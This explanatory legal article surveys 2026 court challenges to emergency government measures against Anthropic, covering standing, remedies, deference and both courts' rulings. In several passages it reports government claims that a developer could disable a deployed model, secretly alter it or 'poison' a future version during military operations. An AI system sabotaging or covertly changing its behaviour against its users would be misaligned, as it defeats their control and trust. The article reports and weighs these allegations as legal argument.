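# Court challenges to emergency measures against AI companies

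## How an emergency order against an AI company reaches a court

An emergency measure against an AI company is a government order, issued quickly and outside ordinary rulemaking, that restricts the company, compels it to act or takes something from it. In ordinary rulemaking, a US agency usually spends many months publishing a proposal, collecting comments and explaining its final choice, whereas an emergency order can take effect the day it is issued. A company that objects can sue in federal court and may get a ruling within days if it has a legal claim the court can hear.

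Most of the litigation so far dates from 2026 and involves Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Early that year, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) deploy Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded with bans. In June, in a separate dispute, it restricted two Anthropic models under export law.

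### Five kinds of measure

Emergency measures differ in what they do to a company, and that largely determines which claims the company can bring.

Some orders stop an activity, such as a training run or the sale of a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

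Other orders exclude a company from government work but leave its products on the market. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a supply chain risk designation against Anthropic. Such a designation is a finding under procurement law that a supplier's technology endangers national security. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), one of the two statutes he used allows an agency to refuse contracts with the supplier and to bar its other contractors from using the supplier on agency work.

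A government may also order a company to hand something over. After a cyberattack, for example, an agency might demand the logs of the AI agents involved or a copy of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its architecture they make up the working model. Timing matters more for these orders than for most, because a judge who later makes the agency return the files cannot undo what its staff have read.

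Some orders go further and take or destroy property. In the classic American example, President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A comparable order against an AI company would put its compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) under federal control, or require the company to erase its model weights.

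Finally, the government can compel a company to provide a service. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to force the company to supply Claude without its usage limits. He also threatened to exclude Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the two threats together as evidence against the government, because the first implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the second implied that it was a danger to national security.

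### Who can sue, and when a case ends

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means it has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. A company named in an emergency order will rarely fail this test, but it must still provide evidence. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reminded the parties that the challenger's opening brief must cite evidence establishing standing by a "substantial probability".

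Customers have a harder time suing. An American business that lost Fable 5 in June had a real injury, but the order covered only foreign nationals, and government lawyers could have blamed the injury on Anthropic's decision to withdraw the model for everyone. The business would have had a fair answer in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Supreme Court accepted an injury that depended on other people's predictable reactions to the government's action. Trade associations can sue for their members if at least one member could sue alone, the case fits the association's purpose and no member needs to take part individually. States can sue over their own losses, for instance when a federal order cuts off a model that state agencies use, but they ordinarily cannot sue the federal government just to protect their residents.

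Many outsiders took part in the designation dispute only as amici curiae, or friends of the court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists amicus briefs from technology trade groups, civil liberties organisations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges. An amicus can argue but cannot obtain relief or keep the case going if the company settles.

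A court must also dismiss a case as moot once it can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. This is a serious obstacle to challenging a short-lived order. The Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's earlier suit over the designation took seventeen days to go from filing to a preliminary ruling. If the company had sued over the export order on the Monday after it was imposed and the case had moved at the same pace, the ruling would have come on 2 July, two days after the restrictions were lifted.

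A court can still decide a challenge after the measure has ended in two main situations. The first is when the defendant stopped voluntarily and has not made it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not done so, because it still defended the bans and would not agree to an order against them. The second is when the dispute is too brief to litigate in full and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. A company under an export order that lasted eighteen days could make that argument, but it would have to show that a second order was a realistic prospect.

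### Three routes into court

The most common route is a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the federal law that sets how agencies must act and lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency action. An action is arbitrary if, among other things, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges decide this mainly from the administrative record, the file on which the agency based its decision. This helps those challenging a rushed order, because the file may contain little to support it. In Anthropic's case, the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

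An APA claim requires a final agency action, which completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. When President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic, some issued termination orders and others took only interim steps. The California court let the claim over his instruction proceed to judgment against nine departments and agencies. It rejected the claim against five others, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. The President is not an agency, so plaintiffs sue the officials who carry out his orders.

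A constitutional claim rests on a right rather than on the quality of the agency's reasoning. The likely grounds are the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fifth, which guarantees due process and compensation for private property the government takes. On these claims the judge may look beyond the agency's file, which helps a company that wants to prove a hidden motive. In *Governing AI R&D*, a survey of litigation risks for AI rules, Mark and Scher (2025) rated due process concerns negligible for a licensing system. Six months later a federal judge found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process. The two assessments are compatible because a licensing law includes hearings and other procedures that emergency orders tend to skip.

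An ultra vires claim alleges that an official acted without any legal authority. A plaintiff can bring one even where an APA claim is unavailable. *Youngstown* is the model for this kind of claim, which is the hardest of the three to win. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a plaintiff does not state a constitutional claim merely by alleging that the President exceeded his authority under a statute. In California, Anthropic won on its other theories but lost on this one because it did not show that the President had clearly exceeded his background constitutional authority.

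Congress has narrowed these routes for some measures. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control functions from APA review, according to its text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. Commerce cited that Act in its June letter to Anthropic, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, so a challenger would probably have had to rely on the Constitution or an ultra vires claim. Other statutes contain an exclusive-review clause, which sends all challenges to one named court. For example, suppliers excluded under one procurement law must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

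Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, only one of which had such a clause, so on 9 March the company filed two cases, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit. It won the California case in August and lost the D.C. Circuit case in September; a petition for rehearing was pending in November. It was unclear whether the first California ruling covered both designations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it did not affect the second designation, though it could also be read as blocking enforcement of both.

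### What a court can order

The fastest form of relief is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which preserves the status quo until the court can hold a hearing. A judge may grant one without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable injury, and it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining preliminary injunction*). Anthropic asked for a TRO in March, but the judge wanted a fuller record and time for the government to respond, so she instead took up its request for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while the lawsuit continues.

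To obtain a preliminary injunction a plaintiff must meet the four-factor test of *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). It must show:

- a probable win on the merits, meaning the legal claims themselves;
- a likelihood of irreparable harm if the measure stays in force during the lawsuit;
- a balance of hardships in its favour;
- a public interest in blocking the measure.

When the government is the defendant, the last two factors merge, so the court weighs the company's losses against the danger officials describe. Courts also differ in how strictly they apply the test. Rijo notes that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, accepts "serious questions" on the merits if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, while other circuits require a full showing on every factor.

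In a suit against a private defendant, lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because the defendant can be ordered to pay damages, or money for harm already done. The APA does not provide damages against the federal government. In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's financial losses would count as irreparable if it had no way to recover them. The court still refused interim relief, without deciding who was likely to win, because it gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict. A company can therefore have a substantial case and real losses and still remain subject to the order while it litigates.

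Anthropic had sought a stay there. A stay suspends the legal force of a government action or a lower court's ruling during review, whereas an injunction forbids people to do certain things. The test for a stay is close to *Winter*'s, though the applicant needs a "strong showing" on the merits. A court can grant both at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred officials from enforcing the bans and stayed the designation's effective date. The court required a bond of only $100 from Anthropic and delayed the order's effect for seven days. The order left the Department of War free to stop using Claude by lawful means, so it did not guarantee that Anthropic would regain the department as a customer.

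The usual remedy in a successful APA case is vacatur, which cancels the agency action for everyone. A judge may instead send the matter back to the agency and leave the order in force, depending on how serious the errors were and how much disruption cancellation would cause. The D.C. Circuit has done this with security designations whose only defects were procedural, so a company that proves only a procedural error may win its case and remain under the order. A permanent injunction can go further than vacatur by barring officials from repeating the conduct. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), however, federal judges have had less room to extend injunctions to people outside the case.

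One important substitute for damages is just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay the owner when it takes private property, even if the taking is lawful.

### Deference on threats and deference on statutes

National security deference, the weight courts give to executive judgments about threats, remains strong, and the D.C. Circuit relied on it in April. It is separate from Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

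The Anthropic designations involve both an assessment of a threat and an interpretation of the law. A judge will hesitate to contradict the Department of War on whether a future version of Claude might fail in a military operation. Whether the law covers that risk depends on what the statutes mean. One of the two statutes concerns sabotage by "an adversary", the other sabotage by "any person". A judge could accept everything the military says about the danger and still hold that an American supplier in a contract dispute is not an adversary. In practice, it is often hard to separate the threat from the legal question, and government lawyers have a reason to emphasize facts and risk while company lawyers have a reason to focus on the wording of the law.

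The first of three views on how far courts constrain emergency measures is that judges will mostly defer to the government, because they lack the information to second-guess a claimed danger and fear the consequences of being wrong. The second is that judges will mostly restrain the government, because officials acting in haste compile thin records and skip procedures, and because claiming danger does not give them a power that Congress never granted. The two views differ on how much evidence of urgency a judge may demand, whether a company's losses can outweigh a risk that officials describe but cannot fully document, and whether models and their outputs count as protected speech.

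The third view is that companies will mostly bargain, so judges will seldom get to decide. Its supporters can point to June, when the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges in its letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), and the models went offline with what the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka called "no litigation window". But Anthropic had sued the same administration three months earlier, so AI companies do not always avoid litigation. The disagreement is over what leads a company to sue or bargain: how quickly a court can act, how much the company stands to lose by complying, and how much it needs from the government afterwards.

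## The case for judicial deference to emergency measures

The argument for deference starts with how little a judge can learn in a few days. An official who orders a company to withdraw a model may have intelligence reports, classified test results and staff who follow the threat full time. The judge has two sets of briefs, some sworn statements and perhaps a closed session with government lawyers. Testimony from the company's engineers may not resolve the uncertainty, because developers cannot fully predict what a new model will do. When the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

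Supporters also argue that wrongly blocking an emergency order is a worse mistake than wrongly leaving it in force. A company wrongly kept under an order for a month loses a month of sales, but if a judge wrongly blocks the order, someone may steal the model's weights or use the model in an attack, and no later ruling can reverse that. This argument suits orders that pause a product but is much weaker for irreversible ones, such as an order to erase weights.

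Another argument for deference is accountability. Voters can punish a president who misjudges a threat, whereas federal judges hold office for life and do not have to manage the consequences. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief on the government's side. Thayer (2026) argued in *In Claude We Trust?* that the federal government, including Congress, should set the terms of war, and that no company should. But he accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, so the dispute is over how much review there should be.

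Another argument for deference is that Congress writes many emergency powers in broad terms because it cannot foresee the emergency, so a judge who reads narrow limits into those terms overrides legislators as well as officials.

### The Supreme Court precedents

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held, 5–3, that the board hearing his appeal could not review the merits of the denial. Granting a clearance means predicting whether someone might compromise secrets, and the Court thought outsiders were poorly placed to decide how much risk the Navy should accept. The Court made an exception for cases where Congress has specifically provided otherwise. That limits *Egan*'s use in the Anthropic dispute, because Congress did provide for judicial review of the designation.

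*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) went further, because it involved a criminal law and private citizens' speech. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two groups on the government's terrorism list how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court upheld the ban on such training, 6–3. It accepted the judgment of Congress and the executive that even peaceful help frees up a group's resources and lends it legitimacy, and did not demand hard proof in each case. The Court said that deferring on facts did not mean giving up its own role, and its ruling left people free to speak independently in a listed group's favour.

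In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld 5–4 a presidential proclamation restricting entry by nationals of several countries, most of them Muslim-majority. The challengers cited the President's hostile statements about Muslims. The Court considered those statements but asked only whether a legitimate security reason could plausibly explain the policy. Government lawyers can cite the case when officials have insulted a company before restricting it. But the case concerned the admission of foreigners, where courts have long been unusually lenient toward the government, and an American company can claim more constitutional protection than a foreigner seeking entry.

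### The refusal to suspend the designation

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 27 February to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, and the company refused on 26 February. He made the designation on 3 March. On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation during the lawsuit, and the court refused four weeks later.

Much of the April order assessed Anthropic's losses. The company claimed constitutional as well as financial injuries, but the D.C. Circuit treated them all as mainly financial. It reasoned that an earlier hearing would have helped Anthropic only to keep its contracts, and that the company had not shown that the dispute was deterring it from speaking. The judges also had evidence that the losses were limited. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast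 majority of its customers were unaffected. Some press coverage suggested that the publicity had brought the company new business.

The court gave more weight to the burden on the military. Claude needed regular updates from Anthropic, and the two sides had recently disagreed about which operations the existing usage policy allowed. Citing *Hawaii*, the court said it would not lightly override the Department's security judgments. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court had similarly lifted limits on Navy sonar training because it gave more weight to officers' views on readiness than to possible harm to whales.

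The order was narrower than the "resounding victory for military readiness" that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche claimed in comments reported by the Maryland radio station WFMD. The court called Anthropic's challenges "substantial", found almost no precedent on the questions they raised and put the case on a fast schedule. No judge recorded a dissent, including Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic.

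The refusal mattered because, even on an expedited schedule, the deadline for removing Claude passed before the court decided whether the Department could remove it. On 6 March the Department had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September. The court ruled on 25 September.

### Section 4713, step by step

The designation before the D.C. Circuit rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that section, as the D.C. Circuit set it out, the head of an agency normally has to:

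1. notify the supplier and give it an opportunity to respond;
2. determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk;
3. determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
4. specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take.

The agency head can postpone the first step if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must notify the supplier as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

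Hegseth used the urgency provision. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March, but Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March. It had sued ten days earlier. The main supporting document was a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to alter Claude's weights and safeguards, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court file linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

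The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Rao. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covered. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

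On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every major contractor, which would have been slow, costly and uncertain. This is a generous reading of the requirement, because an agency can nearly always say that a narrower measure would take longer. The Department also had an obvious alternative. It could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, pointed out.

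### What counts as a supply chain risk

The central legal question was what Congress meant by "supply chain risk." Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that the definition required ill intent because Congress was concerned with hostile states and other bad actors.

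Katsas disagreed. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. Neither definition implies a bad motive. Anthropic controls what Claude will do, and Claude sometimes declines a task as a result. The majority considered that sufficient, regardless of the company's good intentions.

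Anthropic's best factual reply was that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in the models the Department was using. The majority answered that the Department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, had raised the same concern before the California court in March. Anthropic, he said, might object to an operation and then change the software so that it no longer worked as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

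The majority said it owed the Department "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments. Katsas reached the majority's reading of "manipulate" through dictionary definitions and other ordinary tools of interpretation, without relying on that deference. But a broad definition makes deference on the facts more powerful, because it leaves a judge few legal limits to enforce.

### Late notice and the speech claim

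Anthropic argued that the Department had no urgent reason to skip advance notice, but the majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his decision. The majority reasoned that because the company had already made its case and failed, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The constitutional due process claim also failed, because the need to act quickly justified giving notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion.

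This part of the ruling could be especially useful to other agencies because it lets them act first, hear the company later and cite their own refusal to reconsider as proof that the delay did no harm. But officials may be harder to persuade once they have announced a decision, which is a large part of the reason for holding hearings beforehand.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. But a retaliation claim also requires proof that the speech caused the punishment, and the majority found none. It concluded that the Department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The California court had reached the opposite conclusion about motive in the parallel case.

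### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson had called the designation "spectacular overreach" during the May argument (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute. Words in a list usually take some of their meaning from the words around them, and "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson therefore concluded that "manipulate" covers similar acts of deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She found support in the legislative history, which showed that Congress was concerned about what she called "nefarious actors".

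In Henderson's view, Anthropic had deceived nobody, because it had put its restrictions in a contract and enforced them openly. She did not think Congress had meant to treat that as a security threat. She also objected that the majority's definition turned a risk into a certainty, since any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Department dislikes would be sure to "manipulate" its product simply by doing what the contract allowed. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk a designation of its own.

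The wording partly supports each judge. Katsas's reading is helped by the fact that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and that people can extract data for innocent reasons. But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, the word "sabotage" adds nothing, and a vendor that ships a routine update could meet the definition. Henderson's reading avoids that result and fits the history better. Kevin Frazier also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the congressional record points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority described.

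### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned in its petition that the majority's definition would give the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also challenged the harmless-error ruling, noting that Hegseth had justified the urgency in a single sentence.

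Anthropic complained that it had received less due process than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The comparison has a basis in the court's own precedent. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the government must give such a group notice and a chance to respond before designating it, unless the government shows a particular need to delay them. Anthropic's petition also quoted Hegseth's public attacks on its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology" as evidence of retaliation for its speech.

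Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for one. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with California make a rehearing plausible. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. If the court agrees to rehear a case, it usually cancels the panel's judgment, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it.

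### Buying a model and banning one

The main objection to relying on this ruling elsewhere is that it concerned government purchasing. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may decide whom to deal with and on what terms. Section 4713 covers only agency contracts and the subcontracts under them, and the Department left its contractors free to use Claude in their other work. An order to stop selling a model to everyone would need a different statute and do far more damage.

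Several of the D.C. Circuit's reasons would not apply if a regulator ordered an AI model off the market. Blocking the order would not force the military to work with a supplier it distrusts. The harm would extend to every customer who depended on the model, so a court could hardly call it "relatively contained", as the April order did. A buyer that stops dealing with a supplier leaves the rest of its business alone, but a regulator that bans the product may close that business down. The First Amendment ruling depended on a contract term that the buyer considered essential, and a regulator may have no contract with the company.

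The objection is weaker on facts and timing. *Humanitarian Law Project* did not involve procurement, yet the Supreme Court deferred to the government's account of the danger. The government's power to act before a hearing also extends beyond its own purchases. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy food they considered rotten before the owner had a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been sound. An AI company that loses a month of sales to a mistaken federal order usually has no such remedy, which gives it a stronger argument for a hearing before the order takes effect.

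## The case for strict judicial limits on emergency measures

Supporters of strict limits accept that a judge usually cannot check a claimed danger, and they conclude that the official who claims it should have to do more to support the claim. An official can announce an emergency in a sentence, and any evidence is in the government's files. If a judge accepts the announcement without further support, an official who is mistaken or lying gets the same result as one who is right.

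American courts have been too quick to accept the government's claims of danger before. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the military's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast posed a danger, and upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area they had been ordered to leave. In 1984 a federal judge in San Francisco threw out the conviction after finding that the government had withheld its own agencies' evidence contradicting the claim.

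Supporters of strict limits also worry about who will hold emergency powers next. An official who can withdraw a dangerous model in an afternoon could use an identically worded order against a company that has criticised the president. This worry crosses political lines. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic on behalf of groups including the libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

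Supporters also argue that judges can review emergency measures even if they do not understand AI. A judge can ask whether officials acted as though they believed their own warning, which takes no technical knowledge or prediction of what a model will do. Anthropic won its California case largely on that question.

### Three orders in five days

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth's deadline for the company to accept his terms was still about an hour away. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out.

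A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under those terms, an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to drop either Claude or its military contracts.

The formal designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 followed on 3 March and was much narrower than the posts. It excluded Anthropic only from supplying the Department's national security systems, directly or through another contractor.

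Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all three measures on 26 March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. According to the legal directory Chambers, she also called the President's order a permanent debarment, or ban from government contracts, with no hearing before or after. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

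Lin heard argument on the final outcome of *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July, in a session that Parloff (2026) covered live. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Summary judgment is a final ruling without a trial, and a judge can grant it only when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter.

### The evidence behind the orders

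Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the official negotiating the contract, dated his four-page memorandum 2 March, the first business day after the two posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited the contract dispute, the questions about one operation, the company's alleged demand for an "approval role" in operations, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

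The government dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could shut off Claude. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that a deployed copy of Claude does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Michael repeated the shut-off warning in a declaration on 17 March, but the one he filed a week later left it out and discussed only updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining reason to treat Anthropic differently from its competitors was distrust of the company.

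Officials also acted as though they trusted Anthropic. While the disputed usage limits were in force, the Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

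The government told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was its real fear, signing the contract would not have removed it. This weakens a possible innocent explanation for the email, which is that a buyer might consider a supplier too risky without a certain contract term but acceptable with it.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment in the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff must show three things:

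- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak;
- the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government then has to prove that it *would* have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it *could* have.

Government lawyers said the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed, relying partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). In that case, the gun-rights group alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views, and the Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Officials can suppress speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships, and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic closely fits that description.

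On motive, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without going public. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and a designation came up only after the dispute reached the press. She also took the government's fear of secret changes as a concession that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the contract.

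Lin noted that the orders came a day after Amodei's public statement, but the company also refused the terms in that statement, so the timing fits either motive. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence, because he listed public criticism among the reasons the risk had grown. The breadth of the orders also favours Anthropic, because a fear of sabotage in weapons systems does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

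The government asked for the more lenient *Pickering* balancing test, which gives officials more latitude when they act as an employer or a buyer. Lin held that a government-wide ban and a boycott imposed on private companies went beyond buying, and that Anthropic would win under either test. An order to take a model off the market would also use regulatory power, so a company that had criticized the government and then received such an order could argue for the stricter test.

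The company would still have to prove the motive. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim over an order that contained no hostile language, even though the talking points issued with it did. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticised officials for making flimsy allegations and for attacking businesses on social media. A future official could avoid the second problem by posting nothing. The company would then have to find evidence of retaliation in internal files, which it may not obtain before a short-term order ends.

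### What section 3252 required

Congress passed § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service put malware on the Department's classified networks through a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The statute defines risk more narrowly than § 4713 does, because it covers only acts by "an adversary" and ends with "otherwise subvert" rather than "otherwise manipulate". Lin read the definition as aimed at covert acts. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not subverting anything, and she held that even maximum deference could not substitute for a concrete reason to expect sabotage, which nobody had given.

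She also found that the Department had skipped most of the safeguards in the statute and its own regulations. Like § 4713, the statute required Hegseth to rule out less intrusive measures, but it also required him to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without that explanation. The regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it.

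The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin replied that he might have changed his mind with better information.

She also held that the designation was arbitrary because its stated reasons were a pretext. She relied mainly on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a "contrived" reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Court allowed an official to reconsider a policy even though he had already expressed a preference. But that official took six weeks, whereas Michael produced his analysis in one business day, after Hegseth had publicly announced the result.

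Just Security similarly argues that courts have strong reasons to defer if the Department concludes that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not if the Department uses a security label to punish advocacy.

A more careful agency could avoid some court challenges under a part of § 3252 that bars review of certain actions when the government limits disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued that the bar might cover only the decision to withhold information. The case was a poor test of the bar's scope because government lawyers had filed the entire administrative record publicly.

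### Hearings before and after emergency action

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government deprives someone of liberty or property. Anthropic had no right to a government contract, but Lin found a protected liberty interest under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which applies when the government damages a plaintiff's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, a police chief put up notices naming a woman as an excessive drinker, and the law then barred shops from selling her alcohol. Anthropic had lost both its good name and its right to compete for federal work.

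To decide what procedure is due, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits. They weigh:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Anthropic's interest was large because it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The risk of error was high because Michael had misunderstood how Claude works, and Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected him. The government had shown no urgency, since the Department itself decided when to install each new version. Lin concluded that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond beforehand.

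Courts allow the government to act before holding a hearing in a real emergency. The classic authority is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago*, a 1908 case about destroying spoiled food. The company argued that no emergency existed because the food was already in cold storage. The Supreme Court held that the legislature could reasonably decide to let inspectors destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. If the owner sued afterwards, the inspectors would have to persuade a jury that the food had been bad.

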